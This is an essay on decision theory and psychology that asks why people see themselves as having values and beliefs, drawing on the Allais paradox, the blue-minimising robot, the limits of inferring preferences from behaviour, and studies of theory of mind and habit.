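# Why people see themselves as having values although they do not maximise expected utility

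## What the puzzle is

People usually explain what they do by citing what they want and what they believe. A woman who changes jobs might say that she wanted more time with her children and thought the new employer would give it to her. She is describing herself as an agent who has values (lasting preferences that she ascribes to herself and cites as reasons for choosing) and who acts on them in light of her beliefs. In *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, a short essay on the web forum LessWrong, J. Bostock (2022) wrote that humans think of themselves as utility maximisers although they are not, and that they can even identify the parts of themselves that count as their values and their beliefs. This is puzzling because, if nothing in people works that way, they should have no such parts to identify.

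"Utility maximiser" is a technical term, and algebra settles part of the question of whether people are utility maximisers. Whether they think of themselves that way is a psychological question and much harder to answer. Hardly anyone disputes that much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and copying those around them. These processes are non-rational in the sense that they produce behaviour without computing the value of outcomes. They may still serve a person very well, as when a driver brakes before she has thought about braking.

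### Expected utility

An expected utility maximiser scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility, or score, of $o$.

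*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees her a 5, while leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. To maximise expected utility, she must therefore want things by definite amounts as well as rank them. Most people probably wouldn't claim to find such amounts when they look inward.

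In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed where such amounts could come from. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and laid down conditions on those preferences. A companion entry on rivals to the theory, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), gives four axioms, which in plain words come to this:

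- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. She is never simply unable to compare.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z in her ranking, there is some gamble between X and Z, with the odds set just right, that she finds exactly as good as Y.
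- Independence: if she likes X at least as much as Y, she also likes a chance of X, with Z otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. Whatever two options have in common makes no difference to her preference between them.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Conversely, anyone whose preferences follow expected utility obeys the axioms, so if a person breaks one of them, no utility function fits her choices in this way.

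Philosophers disagree about what the utility function is. Some think it measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire. Others, including many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century and economists today, think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On that view, a person could satisfy every axiom with nothing in her head that corresponds to a utility. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the related point in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the principle of maximising expected utility constrains which acts a person chooses but not how she arrives at them, so someone who brushes her teeth out of habit may still be maximising. A person can therefore be a maximiser without feeling like one, and Bostock's puzzle is about people who feel like maximisers, or seem to, although they are not.

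### The Allais choices

The standard demonstration that sensible people break the axioms comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Mongin (2019) places its invention in the setting of a conference on risk held in Paris in 1952. Allais published it the following year with prizes in hundreds of millions of francs, which later writers turned into millions of dollars. It consists of two choices. In the first, a person can have

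- A: 1 million for certain, or
- B: an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, the options are

- C: an 11% chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing, or
- D: a 10% chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees a million, so taking even a 1% risk of getting nothing looks foolish. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing whichever option they pick, and a 10% chance of winning is so close to 11% that trying for the bigger prize seems sensible.

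Suppose now that she has a utility function $u$, with the amounts in millions. Choosing A over B means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and taking $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Choosing D over C means that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and taking $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1).$$

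The two results contradict each other. No values of $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ can make both true.

It is easier to see what has gone wrong if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

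On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under independence, the column should make no difference, but it plainly does for people who choose A and D.

The contradiction holds even though a fifth million means less to most people than the first, because the algebra assumed nothing about how utility grows with money. *Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays on rationality, presents the same contradiction with prizes of 24,000 and 27,000 dollars.

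A cleverer defence of the theory redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing from option B is worse than getting nothing from D, because the person has given up a certain million and will regret it. If "nothing, with regret" gets its own, lower utility, the conflict disappears, and several philosophers accept this solution. But if theorists may split an outcome in two whenever a choice doesn't fit, they can fit almost any choice, and the axioms risk ruling out no behaviour. Allais himself preferred to give up the theory. He held that people care about the spread of a gamble's possible results as well as their average, and according to Mongin he had a specific argument about how people ought to choose. Decision theorists did not generally treat the example as an empirical refutation of independence until the late 1970s. The share of people who give the conflicting pair of answers varies. John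 Conlisk found it in 43.6% of 236 people in 1989. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022), which draws on 81 experiments, calls the paradox a "fragile empirical finding".

No utility function describes even the two choices of a person who answers A and D. Yet she can explain fluently what she wanted each time, and her reasons will make sense. The algebra doesn't rule out her having wants. Bostock moves rather quickly from the claim that humans are not utility maximisers to the claim that nobody should be able to find values and beliefs in themselves, and that step needs support beyond the algebra.

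### The blue-minimising robot

Some of that support comes from a thought experiment that Bostock had in mind. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot is programmed to roll forward a set distance, sweep the camera around and average the colour values of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue part of the scene and rolls on. The program does nothing else. Anyone watching would call the robot a blue-minimiser, and might guess that it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

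Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's code and learns about the robot only from what it does, so it concludes, like the onlookers, that the robot's mission is to rid the world of blue.

If the robot is in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters. A real blue-minimiser would destroy the projector. Explaining holograms to the module changes nothing, because the firing rule does not use the module's knowledge. If someone fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot does nothing to prevent it. It then shoots at yellow things, even though the module knows they are yellow. Alexander imagines the module horrified and ashamed, wondering why it can no longer work up the will to destroy blue objects.

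Alexander traces the error to the robot's name. One could credit the robot with a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue unless it is a hologram, but that would be like drawing a curve through every point on a graph and calling it a law. The people who commissioned the robot may have wanted to destroy something blue, but the code does not contain that goal. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

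The robot's failure is different from the one in the Allais choices. Someone who picks A and D has preferences, but they violate independence. The robot has no representation of a world with less blue in it, so it has no preferences that could be inconsistent. If people are like the robot, it is doubtful whether they want anything at all, and not just whether their preferences satisfy independence.

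In the discussion under the story, one reader objected that people have structure the robot lacks, because they care about what they really want. If their habits lead somewhere strange, the reader argued, they can be asked what they want and will give a considered answer, even if it is that they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. Another reader replied by describing a robot that gives such an answer and then goes back to shooting blue things. People can say what they value, but it is an open question how much the part of them that says this influences what they do, and how it arrives at its answers.

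Bostock objects that the story seems to beg the question, because Alexander simply gives the robot a part that misreads the rest. This doesn't explain why a machine that only executes strategies would have a part that describes the machine, or why that part would mistakenly report a single clear purpose rather than a bundle of reflexes. Bostock's answer is that people apply to themselves a model that evolved for predicting other people.

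### Self-model, theory of mind, rationalisation, confabulation

The robot's self-model is wrong. A self-model is the description of itself that a mind uses to predict, explain and report its own behaviour. A man who books a later train because he knows he works badly before nine is using his self-model. A self-model may be accurate, flattering or out of date.

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires. For example, a woman sees a colleague stop at the street door, pat his pockets and go back upstairs. She concludes at once that he wants his keys and believes they are on his desk, although she has observed neither the desire nor the belief. The people watching Alexander's robot used the same ability and drew the wrong conclusion.

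Rationalising here means constructing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often adopt those beliefs and desires too. For example, a man buys an expensive coat because he happened to pass the shop in a good mood. By the time he gets home, he has decided that he needed something warm for the winter, and from then on he does look for warmth in a coat.

Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons while believing it to be true. Suppose a shopper always takes the jar of jam at eye level. When her husband asks why she buys that brand, she says that she prefers the taste. Unlike a liar, she believes what she says, though she has never compared that jam with another. The coat buyer also confabulates if he tells his friends, and believes, that he went out that day to find a winter coat. Confabulation differs from rationalisation mostly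 in timing, because a confabulated reason is wrong about the past, whereas a rationalisation that a person adopts can become true of what he does next.

### Three versions of the self-model

The statement that people see themselves as having values can mean several things, and discussions of the puzzle tend to slide between them.

In its strongest form, it means that people think they are literal maximisers, who score the outcomes, weight them by their probability and choose the option with the highest total. Bostock comes close to this in suggesting that people by default picture themselves as a "perfectly rational bayesian homunculus" (Bayesian meaning, roughly, that it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability) and then add patches to account for their irrationality. This is doubtful as a description of what most people think. One reader of the essay replied that most people could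 not even define a utility function for themselves, and described having a fuzzy list of wishes whose priorities shift over time. Another pointed out that earlier generations pictured themselves quite differently, for example as a Christian soul that chooses between rules and desires, or as Freud's id, ego and superego.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people would like their choices to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then let them reconsider any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had picked. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this result with earlier work in which participants often stood by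 choices that broke an axiom. It also reports a criticism that the experimenters showed the real axioms next to nonsensical ones, which may have made the real ones look more attractive than they are. In any case, people can aspire to obey an axiom while knowing that they fall short.

A more modest self-model contains only beliefs and desires, which together cause actions. In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, one speaker says standard decision theory divides up a person's head this way, and calls it a reasonable approximation. This model involves no numbers and does not guarantee consistency. Someone who says "I thought it would rain and I didn't want to get wet" claims only that this belief and this desire moved her to take the umbrella. The person who answers A and D can explain each of her choices in the same way without contradicting herself.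 Evidence would count against her explanations if it showed that something else, such as the order of the options on the page, had moved her and that she had supplied the desires afterwards.

People often go further and treat their values as stable things that already exist and that they can discover or be mistaken about. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives examples: a person thought she wanted something until she tried it, or pursued a goal for years and now suspects that she was following a social script. A commenter on the essay argued that if people are learning about their values, there must be a fact of the matter, and their opinions should be converging on it. Desires that merely drift from year to year would not meet these conditions, though they would fit the belief-and-desire picture.

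Some preferences pass this test easily. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe an Eddie Izzard sketch about an inquisition in which one of the options is death, and remark that no psychological trickery could change anyone's preference there. They consider real-life decisions much murkier. Their example is the choice of a vocation, illustrated by Izzard's taxidermist, who declares that he wants to fill animals with sand. A working taxidermist may well love the trade, but it is far less clear that the love came before the job. It could instead be a constructed preference, formed while making the choice or answering a question about it.

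These versions cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A maximiser whose utilities changed every night would obey all four axioms each day but have no stable values, while a woman devoted to her garden for fifty years might well choose A and D. The Allais choices bear only on the literal maximiser. Most of the other evidence concerns the belief-and-desire picture and the stable values, and comes from psychologists who ask people for their reasons or secretly swap what they chose. The discussion under Bostock's essay also moved away from the literal maximiser. After a reader questioned how old the idea of human values is, a reply defended the claim with two examples that do not involve a utility function: experiments on choice blindness, in which people reportedly fail to notice that the outcome presented as their choice is not the one they chose, and what people think they value in a partner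 or in politics.

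## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

A great many sets of values fit any behaviour, and no amount of watching narrows them down to one. A woman who is unsure what she values therefore cannot settle the question by the method that the onlookers used on Alexander's robot, disregarding what she says about herself and inferring her aims from what she does. Economists infer preferences from choices in much the same way.

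### Every behaviour maximises something

A theorist who reconciles the Allais choices with expected utility by counting "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome need not stop there. She can make the action itself part of the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write down a function that then fits any behaviour at all. In situation $s$, it gives action $a$ the score

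$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the person does } a \text{ in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A utility function can give a score of 1 to whatever a person does and a lower score to every alternative, so that she always maximises it. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C gets 1 for each choice. If the description of a situation includes everything that has happened up to then, the function also fits people who never do the same thing twice. Even Alexander's robot perfectly maximises such a function, which measures only how often the robot follows its program.

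*Altruism and morality* (Hodgson, 2025), a critique of utility maximisation in *Frontiers in Behavioral Economics*, shows how easily economists can reach the same result with more natural-looking wants. If the subject of an experiment prefers 4 dollars to 5, a defender of the theory can suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. If a diner orders steak on one visit and fish on the next, the defender can suppose that the steak was disappointing, or that the diner has since watched a report about mad cow disease. Nobody can observe utility, so no observation can show that a person is failing to maximise it. The economist Paul Samuelson granted in 1937 that "all types of observable behavior might conceivably result from such an assumption".

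Hodgson objects that no evidence could settle whether people maximise utility. He doesn't call the theory a tautology, because it isn't true by definition in the way that a triangle has three sides. People might in fact be maximising nothing, however consistent they look. But the theory rules something out only after somebody has said what people want. Narrower claims, such as the claim that people maximise money, are easier to test. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments across several cultures players rarely ended up with the split that this implies. These results count against the claim that people maximise money, but a theorist can always reconcile them with utility maximisation by adding a taste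 for fairness.

The economist Herbert Gintis, whose work Hodgson discusses, accepted part of this. He and Dirk Helbing wrote that the model represents preferences without explaining them, and that it doesn't imply that anyone is trying to maximise anything. This seems a fair defence of a modelling tool. But a self-model is supposed to describe to a person what she is trying to do, and Gintis and Helbing leave that out.

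On this loose reading, anything counts as a utility maximiser, because some function scores 1 for whatever it does. Bostock is then wrong to say that humans are not utility maximisers, but only for that reason. Such a function can't help a woman decide whether to change jobs, because she would have to know what she was going to do before she could find out what she valued. She could also never fall short of it, whereas people often think they fall short of their values.

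### Armstrong's buttons

If people can fall short of what they value, we have to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outside observer who has a third, X. The agent is programmed to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch to its other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

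Armstrong gives three answers to the question of what this agent wants:

- It wants to press B(0) as often as possible. Pressing X is then like coercive brain surgery, which makes it act against its wishes.
- It wants to press B(1) as often as possible. Pressing X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation.
- It wants to press B(0) when the observer has pressed X an even number of times, and B(1) when the number is odd. Pressing X changes which button gives it pleasure, and the agent is fully rational throughout.

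Each answer fits everything the agent ever does. Reading the program doesn't help either, since the description above is the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that people are no easier to read. They treat behaviour as the result of applying a decision rule $p$ to a reward $R$, which scores the person's actions according to what she wants:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

Here $\pi$ is her complete behaviour, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and $p$ contains all her reasoning, along with her biases and carelessness. Suppose she always takes tea when she could have coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 3 to her and coffee 1, and she picks the higher score. But perhaps tea is worth −3 and coffee −1, and she picks the lower. Either way she drinks tea. The same thing works for any rule and any reward. Let $-p$ be the rule that treats every reward as if it were its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)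 = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A rational person with certain wants and an anti-rational person with the opposite wants therefore act alike. The anti-rational person would even say that she likes tea, because speaking is also an action and follows the same reversed rule. All of the following readings fit the same person.

| Her decision rule | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Take the best option | To do exactly what she does |
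| Take the worst option | To avoid doing exactly what she does |
| Do these things regardless of what she wants | Nothing, or anything at all |
| Act fairly sensibly, with human biases | Friends, money, a warm house |
| The reverse of acting fairly sensibly | The reverse of these |

Occam's razor, scientists' usual policy of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. The readings in the top three rows of the table are an even bigger problem, because they are about as simple as a reading can be. A program for any reading can generate the behaviour by applying the rule to the reward, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of those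 three.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the sensible interpretation of a person's behaviour, and Occam's razor would then select that interpretation, but the designer would already have to know which interpretation was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible reading is more complicated than the silly ones, though they argue for this less formally and call it a conjecture. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible reading has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This makes the sensible reading complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and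 the shortest program for it might contain the sensible reading. In that case the conjecture would be false, though the argument from the minus signs would still stand.

The result came from research on machines that infer human preferences from behaviour. A later paper in that field, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites it when discussing the limits of learning the rule and the reward together.

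### Why a mind would have both beliefs and values

Even if the problem of the minus signs were solved, we would still have to separate what a person wants from what she believes. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. The same preferences can be divided in many ways, a point Dai credits to Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum. Yet the division seems obvious, and people treat beliefs and values very differently because they think beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values can't.

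Suppose a woman's employer is about to move her to city A or city B. She thinks the two equally likely, so each has a probability $P$ of 0.5. Moving to A has a utility $U$ of 1.5 for her, and moving to B has a utility of 0.5. Let $Q$ be $P$ times $U$. The two values of $Q$ add up to 1, as probabilities do, and dividing $Q$ by $P$ gives back the utilities. If we replace each $P$ with the average of $P$ and $Q$ but keep $Q$ the same, dividing $Q$ by the new $P$ gives new utilities.

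| | $P$ | $U$ | $Q = P \times U$ | $P' = (P+Q)/2$ | $U' = Q/P'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

She still prefers A. But the new numbers seem to describe a different woman, who is more confident of going to A and minds less about the difference. The ranking survives whatever the starting numbers, as long as the utilities are positive, because

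$$U' = \frac{2U}{1+U}$$

and this rises whenever $U$ rises.

The example concerns a ranking of events, such as moving to A, and Samet and Schmeidler (2019) give axioms under which a probability and a utility together represent such a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries leave less room for re-mixing probability and utility, because their odds are already stated.

The woman's choices between bets do not show on their own which event she thinks is more likely. If she prefers a ticket that pays 100 pounds in the event of A to one that pays 100 pounds in the event of B, she may think A is more likely, or she may need the money more in A, where rents are higher. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory rules out the second explanation by assuming that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points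 out that a person's choices cannot test this assumption, and that without it infinitely many sets of probabilities are consistent with the same preferences.

Dai tentatively suggested that the division is convenient. A mind that stores $P$ and $U$ has to revise only $P$ when it learns something, whereas a mind that stored $P$ and $Q$ would have to revise both. And if people start with similar beliefs and different values, they can share their conclusions without sharing all their evidence. These would be good reasons for a mind to settle on one division, but they don't show that human minds did so. Dai left open the possibility that the division is an accident of the environment in which humans evolved.

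Even in a simple case, it can be hard to tell beliefs from values. If someone jabs a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, the dog will bark less. One reader of Dai's essay argued that the dog's values haven't changed, since it dislikes pain as much as ever and has only learned that barking brings pain. Another replied that the jabs may just weaken the connections that lead to barking, and that it is then unclear whether a belief or a value has changed.

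### What people have besides behaviour

One reader of Armstrong's post asked what his pen wanted, since it leaves marks on paper until he presses a button and the tip retracts. He suggested that the framework doesn't apply to pens, or to the agent with the buttons. He thought a machine really has a reward if it works by predicting the consequences of its actions and picking the action that scores highest, as a chess computer does. He compared fitting a reward to behaviour in other cases to adding epicycles to keep the Earth at the centre of the solar system. Armstrong answered that many human values, at least the ones people haven't examined much, behave like his agent, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value can sway them. Both may be right, but the reader's proposal requires evidence about a thing's inner workings as well as its behaviour.

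Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which looking at how a person reaches a decision would help show what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob has been playing as if he held that pair. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. She needs to win the hand for the first aim and lose it for the second, but either aim would lead her to call. Her reasoning would differ, though. If she wanted money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. If she wanted to seduce Bob, she would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below a half.

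Someone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, provided that the variable named after the cards actually represents the cards. Brains have no named variables. Some neuroeconomists claim to have found value signals in them, but calling something a value signal is already an interpretation. Armstrong's post concedes that an observer might learn more from a brain's wiring than from behaviour, but adds that this would require extra assumptions.

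People routinely ascribe wants and mistakes to each other, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have got these from observation alone. For example, psychologists call it a bias when the last digits of a shopper's social security number affect what she will pay for wine, although her behaviour would also fit a preference for prices that resemble her number.

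An assumption of this sort can be quite weak. Another reader of Armstrong's post proposed assuming only that the agent learns. Suppose a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If people get better with practice at getting what they want, the toddler wanted the cupcake. But a toddler who wanted the cricket and got steadily worse at getting it would behave the same way. Inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and desires that would have made an action rational, rests on a stronger assumption of the same kind.

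People don't fully share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational, and sometimes changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Even the order of the questions can alter how a person assesses her own values.

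A woman who infers her values from her own behaviour also has to make assumptions. If she concludes from fifty years of gardening that she loves her garden, she is assuming that she mostly does what serves her wants. She may well be right, but she can't establish that from the gardening.

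## The view that people apply to themselves a model evolved for others

Bostock's *Why Do I Think I Have Values?* proposes that humans, who have always had to predict one another, evolved a method for doing so that treats other people as agents with values and beliefs. On this view, people also apply the method to themselves and conclude that they have values and beliefs too, whether or not anything in the brain matches them. A woman who concludes from fifty years of gardening that she loves her garden assumes that people mostly do what serves their wants, and she might have got that assumption from this method.

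Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people model others in roughly this way, but they disagree much more about whether people know their own minds by the same method. Bostock's argument depends on both being true. The essay cites no experiments, but it gives three reasons why evolution would have favoured such a model. Bostock says that the idea arose on the day of writing and might be wrong.

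### Bostock's evolutionary reasons

Bostock suggests one reason for such a model, which is that a hominid competing for position in a group would do well to assume, until he learns otherwise, that his rivals are as capable as possible. A chess program that follows the minimax rule similarly chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will always make the best reply. The most capable rival would be an expected utility maximiser, and the most dangerous would want the same things the hominid does. The assumption is therefore most accurate about the rivals who matter most, since someone who pursues nothing consistently isn't much of a threat. If a rival does a mixture of things, the acts with serious consequences will tend to look purposeful, so an observer can ignore the rest as noise.

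Bostock also thinks the model takes little effort to use. An observer can start by assuming that a stranger wants what humans typically want and acts on everything he can see, and correct these assumptions when they prove wrong. She then has to keep track only of what he knows and which of his tastes are unusual, and work out what someone with that knowledge and those tastes would do.

Finally, Bostock thinks a model that errs towards overestimating people is safer than one that errs towards underestimating them. If someone takes a fool for a schemer, she wastes some effort guarding against him until she finds out. If she credits a man with political ambitions when he only wants to collect interesting rocks, she soon learns that she can ignore him. Taking a schemer for a fool could do her far more harm.

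### Working back from an act to a want

Inverse planning makes the method precise. Suppose a woman can take an apple at a cost of 1, because it is close by, or an orange at a cost of 3, because it is further away. She walks to the orange. An onlooker considers two hypotheses, which he thinks equally likely before she moves:

- $H$: she values the orange 4 units more than the apple.
- $E$: she values them equally.

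What she gets from each fruit is its value minus its cost. The orange costs 2 more than the apple, so under $H$ it comes out ahead by 4 − 2 = 2, and under $E$ it falls behind by 2. People don't always take the better option, and the onlooker allows for this with a logistic choice rule, which makes an option more likely the further ahead it is:

$$P(\text{orange}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $d$ is the orange's lead. If $d$ is 0, she is equally likely to take either fruit. Under $H$ the rule gives a probability of 0.88 that she takes the orange, and under $E$ it gives 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives the onlooker's new opinion:

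$$P(H \mid \text{orange}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

He started out undecided and is now fairly confident that she prefers oranges.

But suppose she has walked to the orange tree every morning since childhood and would have gone there today whatever she thought of oranges. Her walk is then equally likely under $H$ and $E$, so it is not evidence for either and he should stay at 0.5. If his model contains no hypothesis about habit, he still arrives at 0.88. The woman will make the same mistake about herself if she uses the same model to explain why she walked so far.

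Watching her for longer makes this worse. The table compares two onlookers. The first considers only planning, while the second starts out thinking that habit and planning are equally likely, and assumes that a habit would take her to the orange every time. If she is planning, each trip counts as a new choice.

| Trips, all to the orange | Probability of $H$, planning only | Probability of $H$, habit allowed for |
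|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.63 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.56 |

After ten trips, the onlooker without a habit hypothesis is practically certain that she prefers oranges. The other onlooker's probability has drifted back towards 0.5, because even someone who preferred oranges would probably have taken an apple once or twice, so an unbroken run looks more like habit. Repetition also forms habits, so someone whose self-model left them out would be most confident about their preferences in the things they do most automatically.

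Real habits carry a little more information than this. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then took the lever away, paired the food with illness, and brought the lever back. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats carried on, which suggests that they were no longer acting on what the lever would bring them. Still, they had acquired the habit because the food was once worth having. A woman's habitual walk may likewise be decent evidence of what she liked when the habit formed, but poor evidence of what she likes now.

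### What people assume about others

Babies seem to make some of the same inferences. Earlier studies reviewed by Liu (2021) found that infants expect an agent to go around an obstacle if there is one and straight to its goal if there isn't. To do this, infants only need to expect agents to act efficiently. Inferring how much an agent wants something is harder, and Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants can do it in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. According to MIT's *How badly do you want something?*, the agent in the videos was a red bouncing ball that had to decide whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character.

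The infants saw the agent reach two goals equally often but put more effort into reaching one of them, so they could not have worked out which goal it preferred by counting its visits. They expected it to prefer the goal for which it had done more. Babies can't report what they expect, so researchers in this field usually measure how long they look, since they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Liu and colleagues got the same result in three experiments, which varied the height, the width or the steepness of what the agent had to cross. A rule about one visible feature, such as a liking for whatever lies behind a tall wall, would not easily explain all three results.

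The agent was a ball in a cartoon. The infants credited it with a preference although it had none, much as the onlookers did with Alexander's robot. This fits Bostock's claim that people find values where there are none, but it doesn't show that people evolved to find values in rivals in particular. By ten months, babies have also watched many people reach for things, so they may have learned to attribute preferences from experience.

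Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) call this way of reasoning the naive utility calculus. They propose that people assume from a young age that agents choose goals and actions to maximise the reward they expect relative to the cost. They say that we understand "ourselves and others as intuitive utility maximizers", which is close to what Bostock suggested six years later.

An observer who reasons in this way often has to infer costs and rewards together. A man who walks a long way for an orange may love oranges, or he may not mind walking. *The naïve utility calculus* put this idea into a Bayesian model and tested it on people's judgements about agents moving through scenes with several sources of cost and reward. The model fitted those judgements better than simple goal inference did. So people seem to ascribe rough strengths of desire to each other, as well as goals. Expected utility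 theory requires more than this, since someone can weigh a reward against a cost without obeying the independence axiom, and the infants' task involved no lotteries.

These studies leave open whether people also allow for unplanned acts. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest way home, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened, and the participants predicted his route. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that he would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. Real people may take new shortcuts less often than these participants predicted. A study of virtual mazes suggests that after nine repetitions of a route, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is loose, because nobody measured what real commuters would have done on the map.

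The participants did have a concept of habit. When asked to explain why the commuter had stuck to his old road, 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight gave reasons such as routine or autopilot. In a follow-up, the experimenters told participants that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit. These participants thought Bob more likely to miss the shortcut the longer he had been commuting, although their estimates levelled off at about a half. When another group answered a similar question that didn't mention habit, the number of days made hardly any difference to their answers.

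People were much more likely to think of habit in a story about a door knob. A man starts a new job and hears that the knob on his office door will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). Their average answer was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. So when he had the wrong habit, they leaned slightly towards predicting that he would jam the door, despite the warning. In another version, the man with the wrong habit either rushed to fetch his laptop or hesitated at the door. The average was 33 if he rushed and 64 if he hesitated. When participants read that he had jammed the door and trapped a colleague, 32 out of 41 attributed it to habit and only one thought he had done it on purpose.

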